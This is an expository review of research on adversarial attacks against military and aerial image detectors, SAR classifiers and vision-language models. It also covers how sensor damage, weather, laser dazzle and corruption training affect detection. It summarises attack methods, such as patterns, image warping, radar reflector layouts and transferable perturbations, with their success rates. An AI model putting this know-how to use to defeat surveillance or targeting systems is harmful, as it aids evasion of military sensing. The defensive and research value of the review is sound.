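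The attack requires the detector's weights and control of the video stream. The detector dates from 2018 and was mediocre even without an attack. Its mAP on the MT-LB, a tracked carrier, was 0.11 in daytime infrared and 0.07 in visible light. At 4,500 metres its mean mAP was only 0.10, so the reported 100% reduction at that distance means little. All the footage comes from one data collection, with no rain or haze. Van Lier and colleagues say they do not know how well such a pattern would work on better detectors, and that it does not apply to systems that find moving objects without deep learning.

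They also suggest ways to detect the attack. The pattern adds fine detail that real camera optics would normally blur away, so it shows up in spatial-frequency analysis and makes losslessly compressed files larger. Trained operators might see the pattern. A detector that normally reports people and cars may also raise suspicion if it suddenly reports nothing.

### What stolen information is worth

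RAND tested how much an attacker's knowledge of a small classifier affects an attack. The classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to 8% when the attacker had stolen its weights, and to 18% when the attacker had stolen nothing. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who had the training data and the design, but not the weights. This attacker trained a copy of the classifier and cut accuracy to 10%, so having the weights lowered accuracy by only two more points. The true difference may be larger, because the team used Goodfellow's one-step attack, and a stronger method would make better use of exact weights.

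The RAND team also tried keeping spare models in reserve, to swap in if an enemy stole the one in use. Splitting the training data among three models made each weaker. They scored 10 to 12% against an attacker with no inside knowledge, whereas one model trained on all the data scored 18%. Scrambling the pixels before classification made the attacks much less effective but also cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

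These percentages are weak evidence about fielded systems. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels square in ten everyday classes, and the model only had to label each whole picture. A military detector has to find a vehicle that covers only a few pixels of a much larger scene. It is unclear whether fielded systems would be easier or harder to fool. Larger images are usually easier to attack, but an attacker would struggle to collect military training images as suitable as the substitute photographs used here.

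The TNO results expose a further weakness in RAND's experiment, which imitated a different sensor by blurring the substitute model's training images. The blurring weakened the attack by only two points, whereas TNO's patterns lost most of their effect when the real sensor changed. The experiments differ in other ways, since RAND attacked a classifier and computed a separate change for each image, but blurring is a poor imitation of a switch from visible light to thermal imaging. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Defense Department repeat the measurement on models it uses. Their own drone trial with printed patterns came closer to field conditions.

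### Detectors newer than YOLOv3

YOLOv3 is old, but researchers still use it for aerial images. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) made it their main test model in *ARMOR* because of its record in this field, and also tested the more recent YOLOv11. Their attacker has to print a patch and put it on a car. They point out that this attacker is weaker than TNO's, because a patch changes only a small area and its maker cannot use the images the detector will eventually receive. Results for patches therefore do not show how well a detector would handle changes to the whole frame.

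Experiments indicate that newer detectors remain vulnerable to changes across the whole frame. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports that imperceptible perturbations computed on YOLOv8x, the largest YOLOv8 model, also misled smaller YOLOv8 models and several detectors of other types. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) covers transformer-based detectors, which now lead the main detection benchmarks. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to set how much each part of an image influences the others. The attack disrupts attention in the detector's early stages, and a bounded, imperceptible perturbation was enough to make detection collapse.

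How well an attack transfers depends on how similar the models are. The perturbations in *Corrupting Attention* worked across two transformer detectors, DETR and DINO, while attacks designed for older convolutional detectors transferred poorly to transformers. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also reports better transfer between similar networks than between different ones. Attacks can still transfer between different designs, since the YOLOv8x perturbations misled Swin, a transformer, among other models. If an army adapts a popular public detector, an attacker can use the public version as a good substitute, whereas an unusual design gives some protection while it stays secret.

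Even if a pattern made for one camera barely works on another, combining cameras does not necessarily stop an attacker who can alter the images digitally. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) tests detectors that take a visible and an infrared image of the same scene from a drone. The attack, a digital patch called CamoShift, exploits the detectors' assumption that objects in the two images match. A patch computed on YOLOv8 succeeded 89% of the time on that model by a strict measure, 91% on a second detector, C2Former, and 59% on a third, COMO. COMO was harder to fool even when attacked directly, since a patch computed on COMO itself succeeded only 64% of the time.

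*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combined patches computed against image classifiers with natural noise. On everyday photographs, the combination cut the mAP of two widely used detectors, YOLOv8 from 0.37 to 0.16 and YOLOv11 from 0.46 to 0.26. YOLOv11 kept a higher score than YOLOv8 but lost about as many points. Noise probably accounts for much of the fall in both models. For Faster R-CNN, an older detector, the patch alone lowered mAP only from 0.37 to 0.34, and adding noise lowered it to 0.21.

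None of these experiments used military images. Their results make it unlikely that a newer detector than YOLOv3 would have resisted the attack in TNO's vehicle tests if the attacker had its weights, but nobody has repeated TNO's measurement with a newer detector.

### Radar images and their backgrounds

SAR classifiers are just as easy to fool digitally. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, bend the image instead of adding a pattern to it. They divide the picture into a grid of three by three cells and place a control point in the middle of each. Moving a point drags the surrounding image with it smoothly, as if the picture were printed on a thin sheet of metal. The attack solves

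max over ξ of L( f(T(x, ξ)), y ), with the centre point moving at most r₁ and the eight outer points at most r₂

where ξ holds the movements, T bends image x, f is the classifier and y is the correct label. The vehicle sits in the centre cell, so r₁ is small to preserve its shape. The limit r₂ is larger because people are less likely to notice distorted ground.

The team, which had full access to each model, tested the attack on eight classifiers trained on MSTAR's ten vehicle types. Without an attack, the classifiers were 96 to 99.7% accurate. The attack changed an average of 79% of their correct answers to wrong ones, ranging from 71% on ConvNeXt to 86% on Swin. Eight earlier methods averaged 70 to 74%.

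The attacker here adjusts only 18 numbers, two coordinates for each of nine points. Under the linear argument, an attacker's strength comes from controlling a huge number of pixels separately, which this attacker cannot do. The attack still changes many pixels. The reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 8 of the 256 brightness steps, slightly more than the 7 steps for the standard pixel attack. But the bent images kept their structure better, with a similarity score of 0.57 compared with 0.51, where 1 means identical.

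Adversarial training gave less protection against bending than against the changes used in training. For ResNet, one of the classifiers, it lowered the success rate of the standard pixel attack from 79% to 48%, but lowered the bending attack's only from 82% to 63%. Randomised smoothing and JPEG compression left the bending attack's success rate at about 80%. For now, the attacker needs access to the image file. Zhang, Qin and colleagues say that producing such a distortion physically remains difficult, and mention deceptive radar jamming as a possible future method.

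The attack puts most of its distortion into the ground because SAR classifiers rely on the ground. The team used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most influence a model's answer, and found more influence in the background than on the vehicle. Earlier studies they cite also found that the clutter around a vehicle affects the label. Such heat maps are only suggestive, and the team did not test distorting the background alone.

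The way MSTAR was made probably explains this. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, note that all the images of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene from different angles. The ground is therefore a clue to the label. Zhang, Qin and colleagues split the images at random, so pictures of the same patch of ground appear in both the training and test sets.

A classifier that relies on the ground around a vehicle may fail when the same tank drives to a new field, even without an attack. An opponent could also change its output by altering only the vehicle's surroundings. This flaw in the dataset may partly explain the attacks' high success rates. If so, a classifier that had learned the shapes of vehicles might resist attacks better. Testing this would require images of the same vehicles on different ground.

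Lemeire and colleagues simulated an attack that needs access only to the vehicle and its surroundings, not to the image file. The attacker places metal corner reflectors, 30 centimetres on each side, on and around the vehicle. Because the attacker doesn't know where the radar will be, the reflectors have to cover every side. Each one shows up brightly over about a quarter of a circle, so four are used, facing directions 90 degrees apart. A genetic algorithm then searches for the positions and tilts that cause the largest average loss over many viewing angles. The target was AConvNet, a network designed for radar images, which was 99.6% accurate without an attack.

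| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the viewing angle | Correct answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4, placed at random | nothing | 7% |
| 3, optimised | nothing | 41% |
| 4, optimised | nothing | 69% |
| 8, optimised | nothing | 82% |
| 1, optimised | correct to within 45 degrees | 47% |
| 1, optimised | exact | 99% |

Random placement fooled the model only about a tenth as often as optimised placement with the same number of reflectors, so extra bright spots alone explain little of the effect. Training on images with random noise, shifts, rotations and changes of scale did not protect the classifier from the optimised layout. The 99% figure overstates the attack's strength, because the team tested each layout only on the image they had used to compute it. Earlier studies of reflector attacks generally assumed exact knowledge of the angle.

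Layouts computed on AConvNet turned 69% of its own correct answers into errors, and 77% of another network's. Layouts computed on other substitute models were less effective against new models than against the substitute itself, and MobileNetV2 was consistently the hardest to fool.

These attacks were all simulated, and Lemeire and colleagues found no published test of such an attack with a real radar flight. MSTAR's brightness scale is arbitrary, so they had to assume how bright a reflector would look next to a tank. They set its peak at half the brightness of a vehicle's strongest echo, and the success rates depend on that choice. The simulation leaves out echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull, and it doesn't account for parts of the vehicle blocking the radar's view. The attacker must know the radar's technical specifications and position each reflector precisely, possibly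 on top of a hatch or a sight. The attacker must also adjust the layout if the vehicle moves relative to its surroundings.

Experts disagree about whether the reflectors would give the vehicle away. Zhang and colleagues at RAND argue that bright spots attract attention, and that simple software can find them and direct a second sensor to look. Lemeire and colleagues argue that people read radar images so poorly that an attacker has little need for subtlety. RAND's objection is strong where other sensors are available and the area has few other metal objects. RAND's team also restored their detector's performance by retraining it on images with reflectors. Lemeire and colleagues did not test their optimised layouts against a classifier retrained this way, so it is unclear whether the attacker or the defender would gain more from another round of optimisation and retraining.

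### Vision-language models reading aerial images

A vision-language model gives text answers to written questions about an image, so an analyst could ask it what an overhead photograph shows. Attacks on these models can succeed without any access to the model. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to make models describe one overhead photograph as if it were another. They changed each pixel by at most 16/255, twice TNO's bound.

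The attack targets encoders, which turn an image into lists of numbers for the language model to process. Fu and colleagues used five public versions of the CLIP encoder. They adjusted the first photograph in 300 small steps until the encoders' numbers for it resembled those for the second, both for the image as a whole and for its most influential parts. Then they gave the altered photograph to models they had not used in the computation. In one example, the models described a residential area as a car park.

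Another language model judged whether each description matched the second photograph. The attack succeeded in 71 to 88% of cases on five open models, including 71 to 75% on GeoChat and TeoChat, which specialise in overhead images. On GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from 2025, it succeeded in 50% of cases when the photographs to be altered came from one collection and 71% when they came from the other. The best earlier method succeeded in 30% and 39% of these cases. A model that resists current attacks may therefore do much worse against later ones.

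The TNO attack required both the weights and the video stream, but this one needs only the image stream. Many open vision-language models contain a CLIP encoder or a similar one, so the attacker's public substitute resembles part of the real system. GPT-5-mini, whose design OpenAI has not published, was harder to fool but still far from safe. The test images were only 224 by 224 pixels and showed types of land use such as farmland, beaches and ports, so the tests did not measure how often an attacker could make a model overlook one tank in a large scene.

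In *AirflowAttack*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) computed a universal perturbation for infrared images, a single pattern that resembles turbulent warm air. It could change each pixel by up to 100/255, or 39% of the brightness range, which is a large change. The pattern changed the label that CLIP encoders gave a scene in 48.5% of cases on average. Four unoptimised patterns of the same strength, which imitate faults and heat effects such as stripes and sensor drift, changed the label in 28 to 37% of cases. When limited to 20/255, the computed pattern changed the label in only 13% of cases. Su and colleagues selected their images from general collections by file name and metadata, so some may not be infrared.

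On six full vision-language models, the computed pattern had almost no advantage over the unoptimised ones. Qwen2.5-VL identified 35% of scenes correctly without interference, 22% with the computed pattern and 21% with ordinary stripes. On three of the six models, one of the unoptimised patterns lowered accuracy more than the computed one did. The computed pattern lowered it more on the other three, but by two percentage points at most.

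Su and colleagues also report that the attack raised Qwen2.5-VL's score for explaining the heat cues in an image from 87% to 94%. They believe the model treated the pattern as real temperature differences. But all four unoptimised patterns also raised the score to 94%, so an ordinary sensor fault could have the same effect.

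## Measurements of sensor damage, blur and weather

Ordinary image damage can make a detector fail as completely as a computed attack can, though it usually has to change the pixels much more. In one test on drone images, three detectors found no people under simulated darkness. Heavy simulated rain barely affected them on one set of images but left them unable to detect people on another. Most such measurements use civilian images with simulated damage, and the simulations match some real conditions much better than others.

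### How damage reaches the pixels

Each camera pixel counts the electrons freed by incoming light. Light arrives at random, so a pixel that should count N electrons is typically off by about √N, an error called shot noise. Reading out the count adds read noise, which stays the same size however dark the scene is. *Learning to See Through Flare* (Peng, Gemar and colleagues, 2025) gives a read noise of 10.5 electrons for its camera. If a pixel collects 10,000 electrons, the two kinds of noise together are about 1% of the signal. In a scene a hundred times darker, they are 14.5%. Brightening the dark image in software brightens the noise too.

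Fog, smoke and dust scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter other light towards it. The standard model is

I = J × t + A × (1 − t)

where I is the recorded brightness, J the object's true brightness, t the share of its light that gets through and A the brightness of the haze. Suppose a quarter of the light gets through and the haze has a brightness of 0.7. A vehicle at 0.3 on ground at 0.5 then appears as 0.60 on 0.65. The contrast has fallen from 0.20 to 0.05, while the read noise is as large as before. In even fog, doubling the distance squares t, so only a sixteenth of the light would get through.

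Air turbulence bends light by amounts that vary across the frame and over time, so distant objects ripple and flicker in video. *Restore What Matters* (2026) models this distortion as a shift of each pixel plus a blur that varies across the image.

Other faults are simpler:

| Fault | Usual cause | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Dead, stuck or hot pixels | Failed sensor elements | Single pixels stay black, at one value or at full brightness |
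| Missing lines | A failed row or scanning part | Stripes without data |
| Dirty, scratched or cracked lens | Grease, sand, impact | Haze, halos and streaks; a crack can also displace part of the picture |
| Motion blur | Vibration or fast movement during the exposure | Each point smears into a line |
| Defocus | Wrong focus distance | Each point spreads into a disc |
| Heavy compression | Too little bandwidth | Square blocks and lost detail |
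| Dropped packets | A weak or jammed link | Missing, garbled or repeated areas |
| Rain and snow | Particles between camera and object | Streaks or specks, and lower contrast |

Each pixel in a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image adds up echoes from many small reflectors in the same patch of ground. The echoes strengthen or cancel one another depending on the reflectors' exact distances from the radar, which produces speckle, a grain that makes even a uniform field look rough. Speckle multiplies the signal, so it is stronger in bright areas. Averaging L independent looks at the same ground cuts the relative variation to about 1/√L, a rule that *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) uses to set its noise levels. Sixteen looks leave a variation of 25%, and 400 leave 5%, but extra looks usually reduce resolution.

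Phase errors arise when the processor uses a slightly wrong position for the antenna. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, an error of 1 millimetre changes an echo's round trip by 2 millimetres, or 24 degrees of a cycle. If the error varies during the flight, the echoes no longer add up at a single point, and a vehicle's image smears along the direction of flight.

### The ImageNet-C design

Most corruption tests follow *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C. This dataset applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to the ImageNet photographs, each at five severities. Researchers test on the same 75 versions and should not train their models on those corruptions. A model's corruption error for fog, for example, is the sum of its error rates at the five severities divided by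 the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

A small example with invented error rates shows how the score works:

| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| AlexNet | 44% | 50% | 62% | 72% | 84% | 92% |

Summed over the five severities, the new model's error is 250 and AlexNet's is 360, so the corruption error is 250/360, or 69%. The relative corruption error first subtracts each model's clean error at every severity, which gives (250 − 100)/(360 − 220), or 107%. The new model makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet, but fog increases its error rate slightly more.

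Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, had an mCE of 77%, but the relative scores suggested that robustness had declined since AlexNet. The newer networks did better on damaged images mainly because they were more accurate on all images.

Detector benchmarks usually drop the AlexNet baseline. They average the detector's score over all the corruptions and compare the result with its clean score.

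### Aerial and satellite images

*REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 changes at five severities to overhead photographs. It tested detectors built on eight large pretrained models. The detectors' mAP was 0.60 to 0.71 on clean images and fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.08 on the changed ones. Among the forms of image damage, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, hurt six of the eight most, lowering their mAP by 0.07 to 0.14. Blur hurt the other two most. Haze lowered mAP by only 0.03 to 0.07. A change of scale, as when an aircraft flies higher or lower, hurt seven of the eight more than any image damage did.

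Motion blur did much more harm when the models had to label a whole scene. It cut accuracy from 97% to 71% for GeoRSCLIP, the best model, and from 85% to 23% for RVSA.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to image damage when labelling scenes but more sensitive to it when detecting objects. The second conclusion depends on whether the loss is measured in absolute or relative terms. On damaged images, the large version of RemoteCLIP fell by 0.062 mAP, from 0.70 to 0.64, and the small version fell by 0.055, from 0.60 to 0.55. Both lost about 9% of their clean score, and the large version still did much better on damaged images.

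The type of pretraining can matter more than size. Models pretrained to match images with captions lost 5 to 8 points of scene-labelling accuracy on average, while those pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images mostly lost 12 to 29. The gap nearly disappeared in detection. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), an earlier comparison on everyday photographs, also shows large differences between pretrained models. Shot noise cut accuracy from 80% to 56% for ResNet-50, from 84% to 73% for the large pretrained model DINOv2, and from 68% to 34% for MAE, another pretrained model.

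Averages as mild as REOBench's can hide a total failure. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors that search drone images for missing people. They set each detector's confidence threshold on clean images and kept it fixed, as an operator would have to on a mission. The table shows recall (the share of people found) for one detector, YOLOv11, at the highest severity.

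| Condition | SARD, lower altitude | HERIDAL, higher altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Sun glint on water | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Motion blur | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Smoke | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Dust | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Low light | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The worst darkness left 4.5% of the original light, about the level of a dim dusk. At that level, mAP, which covers all thresholds, was also 0.01 or less for every detector, so a lower threshold would not have helped. Even with a third of the light, YOLOv11 found only 18% of the people in SARD and 5% in HERIDAL.

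The two columns differ so much for rain and motion blur because the simulation scales both with image size. At the highest severity, the blur was 100 pixels long in HERIDAL and 16 in SARD, while most people in both sets measured roughly 32 to 96 pixels. A blur result therefore means little without the target's size in pixels. Loss of contrast does not reliably predict how many people will be missed either, since smoke and dust lowered contrast almost equally but dust hid far more people.

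Most of these failures were silent misses, since the remaining boxes were usually still on the person. The exception was sun glint, which increased the Faster R-CNN detector's false alarms on SARD from 33 to 655.

Studies of ship detection in overhead images suggest that testing one corruption at a time understates the problem. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) reports that all three detectors avoided sudden breakdown under mild or moderate damage but consistently failed when severe blur and noise were combined. Turbulence may do harm at lower levels, since even very weak turbulence clearly reduced ship detection in the simulations of *Impact of Atmospheric Turbulence and Pointing Error on Earth Observation* (2026).

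### Infrared images

Corruptions that barely affect visible-light detectors can disable infrared ones. Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025), in *WiSE-OD*, took a Faster R-CNN detector trained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned it on infrared images of pedestrians. Its average precision on clean images was 0.94. At the highest severity, motion blur cut this to 0.78, Gaussian noise to 0.67, snow to 0.13 and loss of contrast to 0.00.

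Without the infrared training, the same detector scored only 0.71 on clean images but 0.47 under loss of contrast. The infrared training had improved clean performance but removed some of the robustness of the original weights. Averaging the two sets of weights recovered much of that robustness, raising the mean score over 14 corruptions from 0.56 to 0.75. The clean score also rose slightly, to 0.96, but the score under loss of contrast was still only 0.11.

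Medeiros and colleagues suggest that contrast matters so much because infrared images already have little of it. Armies can expect low contrast in the field because a parked vehicle and the ground around it can reach almost the same temperature, often around dawn and dusk.

### Failed pixels and calibration faults

A few failed pixels usually do little harm. In driving scenes, *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) found limited effects from dead pixels and minimal effects from banding, while other camera faults affected every detector. The effect of failed pixels also depends on the image background. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) reports that dead pixels hardly affected the recognition of handwritten digits, whose images are already mostly black, while hot pixels cut accuracy by about 45% on the digits but only about 6% on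 small colour photographs.

Salt-and-pepper noise reduced performance so much in REOBench partly because it changes many pixels at once, so it models a bad data link or failing electronics better than a camera with a few dead pixels. A few dead pixels may still cause a model to miss a small target, because they can cover much of a vehicle that is only ten pixels long.

*A comparative analysis of optical sensor artifacts across neural network-based ATR algorithms* (Davidson, 2024) compared detectors on overhead images with random pixel failures and calibration errors. RT-DETR, a transformer, withstood them better than YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN, particularly on large ships. But in the search-and-rescue tests on SARD, RT-DETR had the largest relative losses of the three detectors under floods, fire, storms and dust. A detector that withstands sensor faults may therefore be a poor choice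 for bad weather.

### Laser dazzle

A laser that hits a camera first saturates a few pixels, which then record only their maximum value. As the laser's power rises, light scattered inside the lens saturates more of the surrounding pixels, and the bright area can grow until it covers the target. Dirt and scratches on the lens spread the light further. According to Peng and colleagues, who include researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory, the threshold for permanent damage to silicon sensors is typically a million to a billion times the threshold for temporary saturation.

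Strong lasers can also cause lasting damage to infrared imagers. *Dazzling Evaluation of the Impact of a High-Repetition-Rate CO2 Pulsed Laser* describes a stage at which the imager permanently loses a quarter of its image.

Dazzle causes false alarms as well as misses. Durécu, Vasseur and colleagues found this with early recognition software in *Assessment of laser-dazzling effects on TV cameras by means of pattern recognition* (2007). NATO research groups later ran laboratory and field tests, though these predate today's detectors. One group built computer models of how dazzle affects object detection, and *Visible laser dazzle* (2016) summarises that work using only unrestricted material. Another held an airborne trial in Germany in October 2018, which Eberle, Kinerk and colleagues describe in *NATO SET-249 joint measurement campaign on laser dazzle effects in airborne scenarios*.

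More recently, Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, reports that even a fixed laser, which needs no adjustment during the attack, reduced the accuracy of object recognition. The researchers also built a lightweight program to detect such interference. Simple image filters caught the obvious cases, but subtler ones required analyzing the scene's geometry. In a surveillance system, such an alert would warn the operator that objects may be present even when none appear on the screen.

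Peng and colleagues designed a thin patterned plate that sits in front of the lens and weakens the laser's peak on the sensor. A neural network then repairs the image. They trained the system in simulation for laser peaks up to a million times the saturation level. The network fills saturated areas with plausible content, which is risky in target detection because if the laser covers a tank completely, the network has no data from which to restore it and may fill the area with empty ground.

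### Simulating a particular sensor

The five severity levels in ImageNet-C do not correspond to any particular camera. Defence testers need to know how a model will perform with a given lens, sensor and altitude, but Kitware's *NAML 2026* notes that real test images can be too expensive or impossible to collect. Kitware, a US software company, therefore develops the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) as part of JATIC, a Pentagon programme for AI testing software. It released the stable version 1.0 in April 2026.

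A tester starts with clean images and enters physical settings such as focal length, aperture and atmospheric conditions. The pyBSM library calculates how light would pass through the air and the optics to the sensor, and the toolkit changes the images to match. The tester can repeat this with different settings to find, for example, how small the aperture can be before the detector starts to miss vehicles. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* divides the effects on an image into those before the sensor, those inside it, such as noise and blur, and those after it, such as compression.

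NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) calls the results "indicative rather than authoritative" and warns against using them as the only validation of a model. By February 2026 Kitware had checked that the software's calculations were correct and reproducible, but it was still collecting real degraded images for comparison. The default settings assume a visible-light colour camera, so infrared and radar need their own parameters, and the toolkit does not model the full physics of every sensor. It applies effects one after another, whereas in a real camera they occur together and can interact. Kitware has run tests on maritime and wide-area aerial images, but much of that data is not public.

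A model of a single fault can be very accurate. *veriFIRE* (2026) used the sensor manufacturer's blur model for a wildfire detector. Laboratory measurements had shown that the model's error was much smaller than the sensor's noise. The model also covered the slight differences in blur between units of the same sensor. Models of weather and smoke are harder to validate because nobody can fully measure these conditions in a laboratory.

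### How well simulated damage predicts real failure

The most direct check of simulated corruptions against real ones uses street scenes. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues tested many models that label every pixel of an image. They measured how closely the models' scores on simulated corruptions correlated with their scores on real photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night.

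| Simulated | Real | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. The average score is useful for choosing between models, but scores on simulated fog explain only about 12% of the variation in scores on real fog (0.35 squared). Oddly, frost predicted real fog better than simulated fog did. The poor result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. A correlation also measures only how models perform relative to one another, so even a perfect correlation would not show how many vehicles an army's detector will miss.

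Simulated severities can also lie far outside the normal range. In *AVID*, Raghavan, Rao and Sethu Selvi (2026) built a benchmark from visible and infrared footage of distant drones and birds. Its mildest Gaussian noise is about 17 times as strong as the noise they estimated in the clean visible-light frames, and 8 times that in the infrared ones. The estimate is rough, and video compression may have removed some of the original noise, but a detector that fails at "severity 1" on this scale could still work well with an undamaged camera. Real footage in bad weather is scarce. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), the main benchmarks for spotting drones from the ground contain only clear-weather recordings.

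Vinaykumar and Kamasani checked their darkness simulation against 300 real night images from drones. YOLOv11 found 2 of the 759 people in them, close to the zero recall in the simulation. The match is limited evidence that the simulation is accurate, because the night images show lit city streets and the detector was trained on staged rescue scenes. They did not run a daytime test on the same streets, which would have shown how much of the failure was due to darkness.

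They then trained the detector further on mildly darkened images. In the worst simulated darkness, its recall rose from zero to 0.19, but on the real night images it found only 4 of the 759 people. Tests on simulated images alone would have suggested that the night problem was partly solved.

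## Experiments in training on corrupted images

Training on corrupted images works best when the damage in them closely resembles the damage in the images the model later processes. The rescue detector, for example, improved in simulated darkness but barely improved on real night images. Since 2018, researchers have measured how much this training helps with other kinds of damage. More recent experiments test similar training against objects and patterns that an opponent places in the scene.

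### The procedure

1. Choose the corruptions and a range of severities for each.
2. Degrade copies of the training images, either in advance or afresh each time the model sees an image.
3. Keep the original labels and boxes.
4. Train on a mixture of clean and degraded images.
5. Test on new images, both clean and degraded.

In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

(1 − λ) × E[ L(θ, x, y) ] + λ × E[ L(θ, c(x), y) ]

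where L is the loss, x an image, y its label, c a randomly chosen corruption and λ the share of degraded images. Two of the experiments below degraded half of the training images.

Corruption should not be so severe that it makes the labels false. If simulated fog hides a tank completely but its bounding box stays, the detector learns to report tanks in blank fog. If a corruption shifts or rotates the image, the boxes have to move with it. A detector can also score well on the test set by remembering scenes it saw in training, so *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* kept each video and all its foggy versions together, either in the training set or in the test set.

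### Carry-over to corruptions outside the training set

Early results were discouraging. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained separate networks on different distortions of photographs in 16 everyday categories. Each network beat human viewers on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than guessing on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

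Training on many distortions at once did not prepare networks for a new one. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight distortions, including one of two kinds of noise, and tested them on the other kind. The networks coped with all eight but were only 11 to 14% accurate on the new noise. Guessing would give 6%, and a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) had more success with noise in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They started with a ResNet-50 trained on clean ImageNet photographs and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half of each batch. The best noise level they found was about 0.5, or half the brightness range. On the 12 ImageNet-C corruptions that are not noise, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.9%. Rusak and colleagues note that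 Geirhos's team had used far stronger noise. Noise training recovered only about five of the 34 points that the ordinary network lost to these corruptions.

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, relied on variety instead. For each training image x, their software builds three altered versions by applying one to three random operations, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of brightness levels. It then blends them with each other and with the original:

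x′ = m × x + (1 − m) × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

The weights m, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are random. Blending keeps the picture recognisable, whereas a long series of operations can make it unrecognisable. The training loss also penalises differences between the model's outputs for the original and two blended versions.

AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. In an experiment on small photographs, the parts of AugMix were added one at a time. Random operations alone cut the average error on corrupted images from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding blending lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 11.2%.

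To make the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues removed training operations that overlapped with the test corruptions, such as changes in contrast. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed that this precaution may not be enough, because two operations with different names can produce similar pictures. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph produces an image that looks much like motion blur. Training on these overlaid images helped against motion blur, but training on colour changes did not.

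They also found a way to measure the resemblance. A trained network converts each image into a list of numbers, and f is the average change in those numbers when an operation alters the image. The distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then

d = min over a of ‖ f(a) − average of f(c) ‖

where a runs over 100,000 sampled training operations and c over samples of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues compared 512 training schemes on small photographs. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a shorter distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. For changes in brightness, the distance predicted little. When they tested popular training methods on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, much of the improvement disappeared, although some methods still helped.

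A few similar examples can be enough because the formula uses the closest training operation, not the average one. In one test, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values. The error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the training images was almost zero. An army could therefore cover many known sensor faults by giving each a small share of the training set, but unanticipated faults would remain a problem.

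### Recent results on fog, blur and noise

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* measured the benefit at ten fog densities for detectors that spot drones from the ground in visible-light video. The researchers trained one YOLOv5m detector on clear images and another on equal numbers of clear and foggy ones, and repeated each training run three times. The table shows the average mAP@50:95 at selected densities.

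| Fog density | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.12 | 0.038 | 0.243 |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

Training on foggy images helped most at a fog density of 0.09, where it raised mAP by 0.320. Both detectors failed in the thickest fog, probably because the images retained too little contrast for training to help.

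The detectors differed mainly in confidence. At densities of 0.09 and above, the clear-trained detector made no confident correct detections, while the fog-trained one still made many with a confidence near 0.8. Both placed their remaining correct boxes accurately. With a fixed confidence threshold of 0.5, the clear-trained detector would have reported almost no drones, while the fog-trained one would still have reported some.

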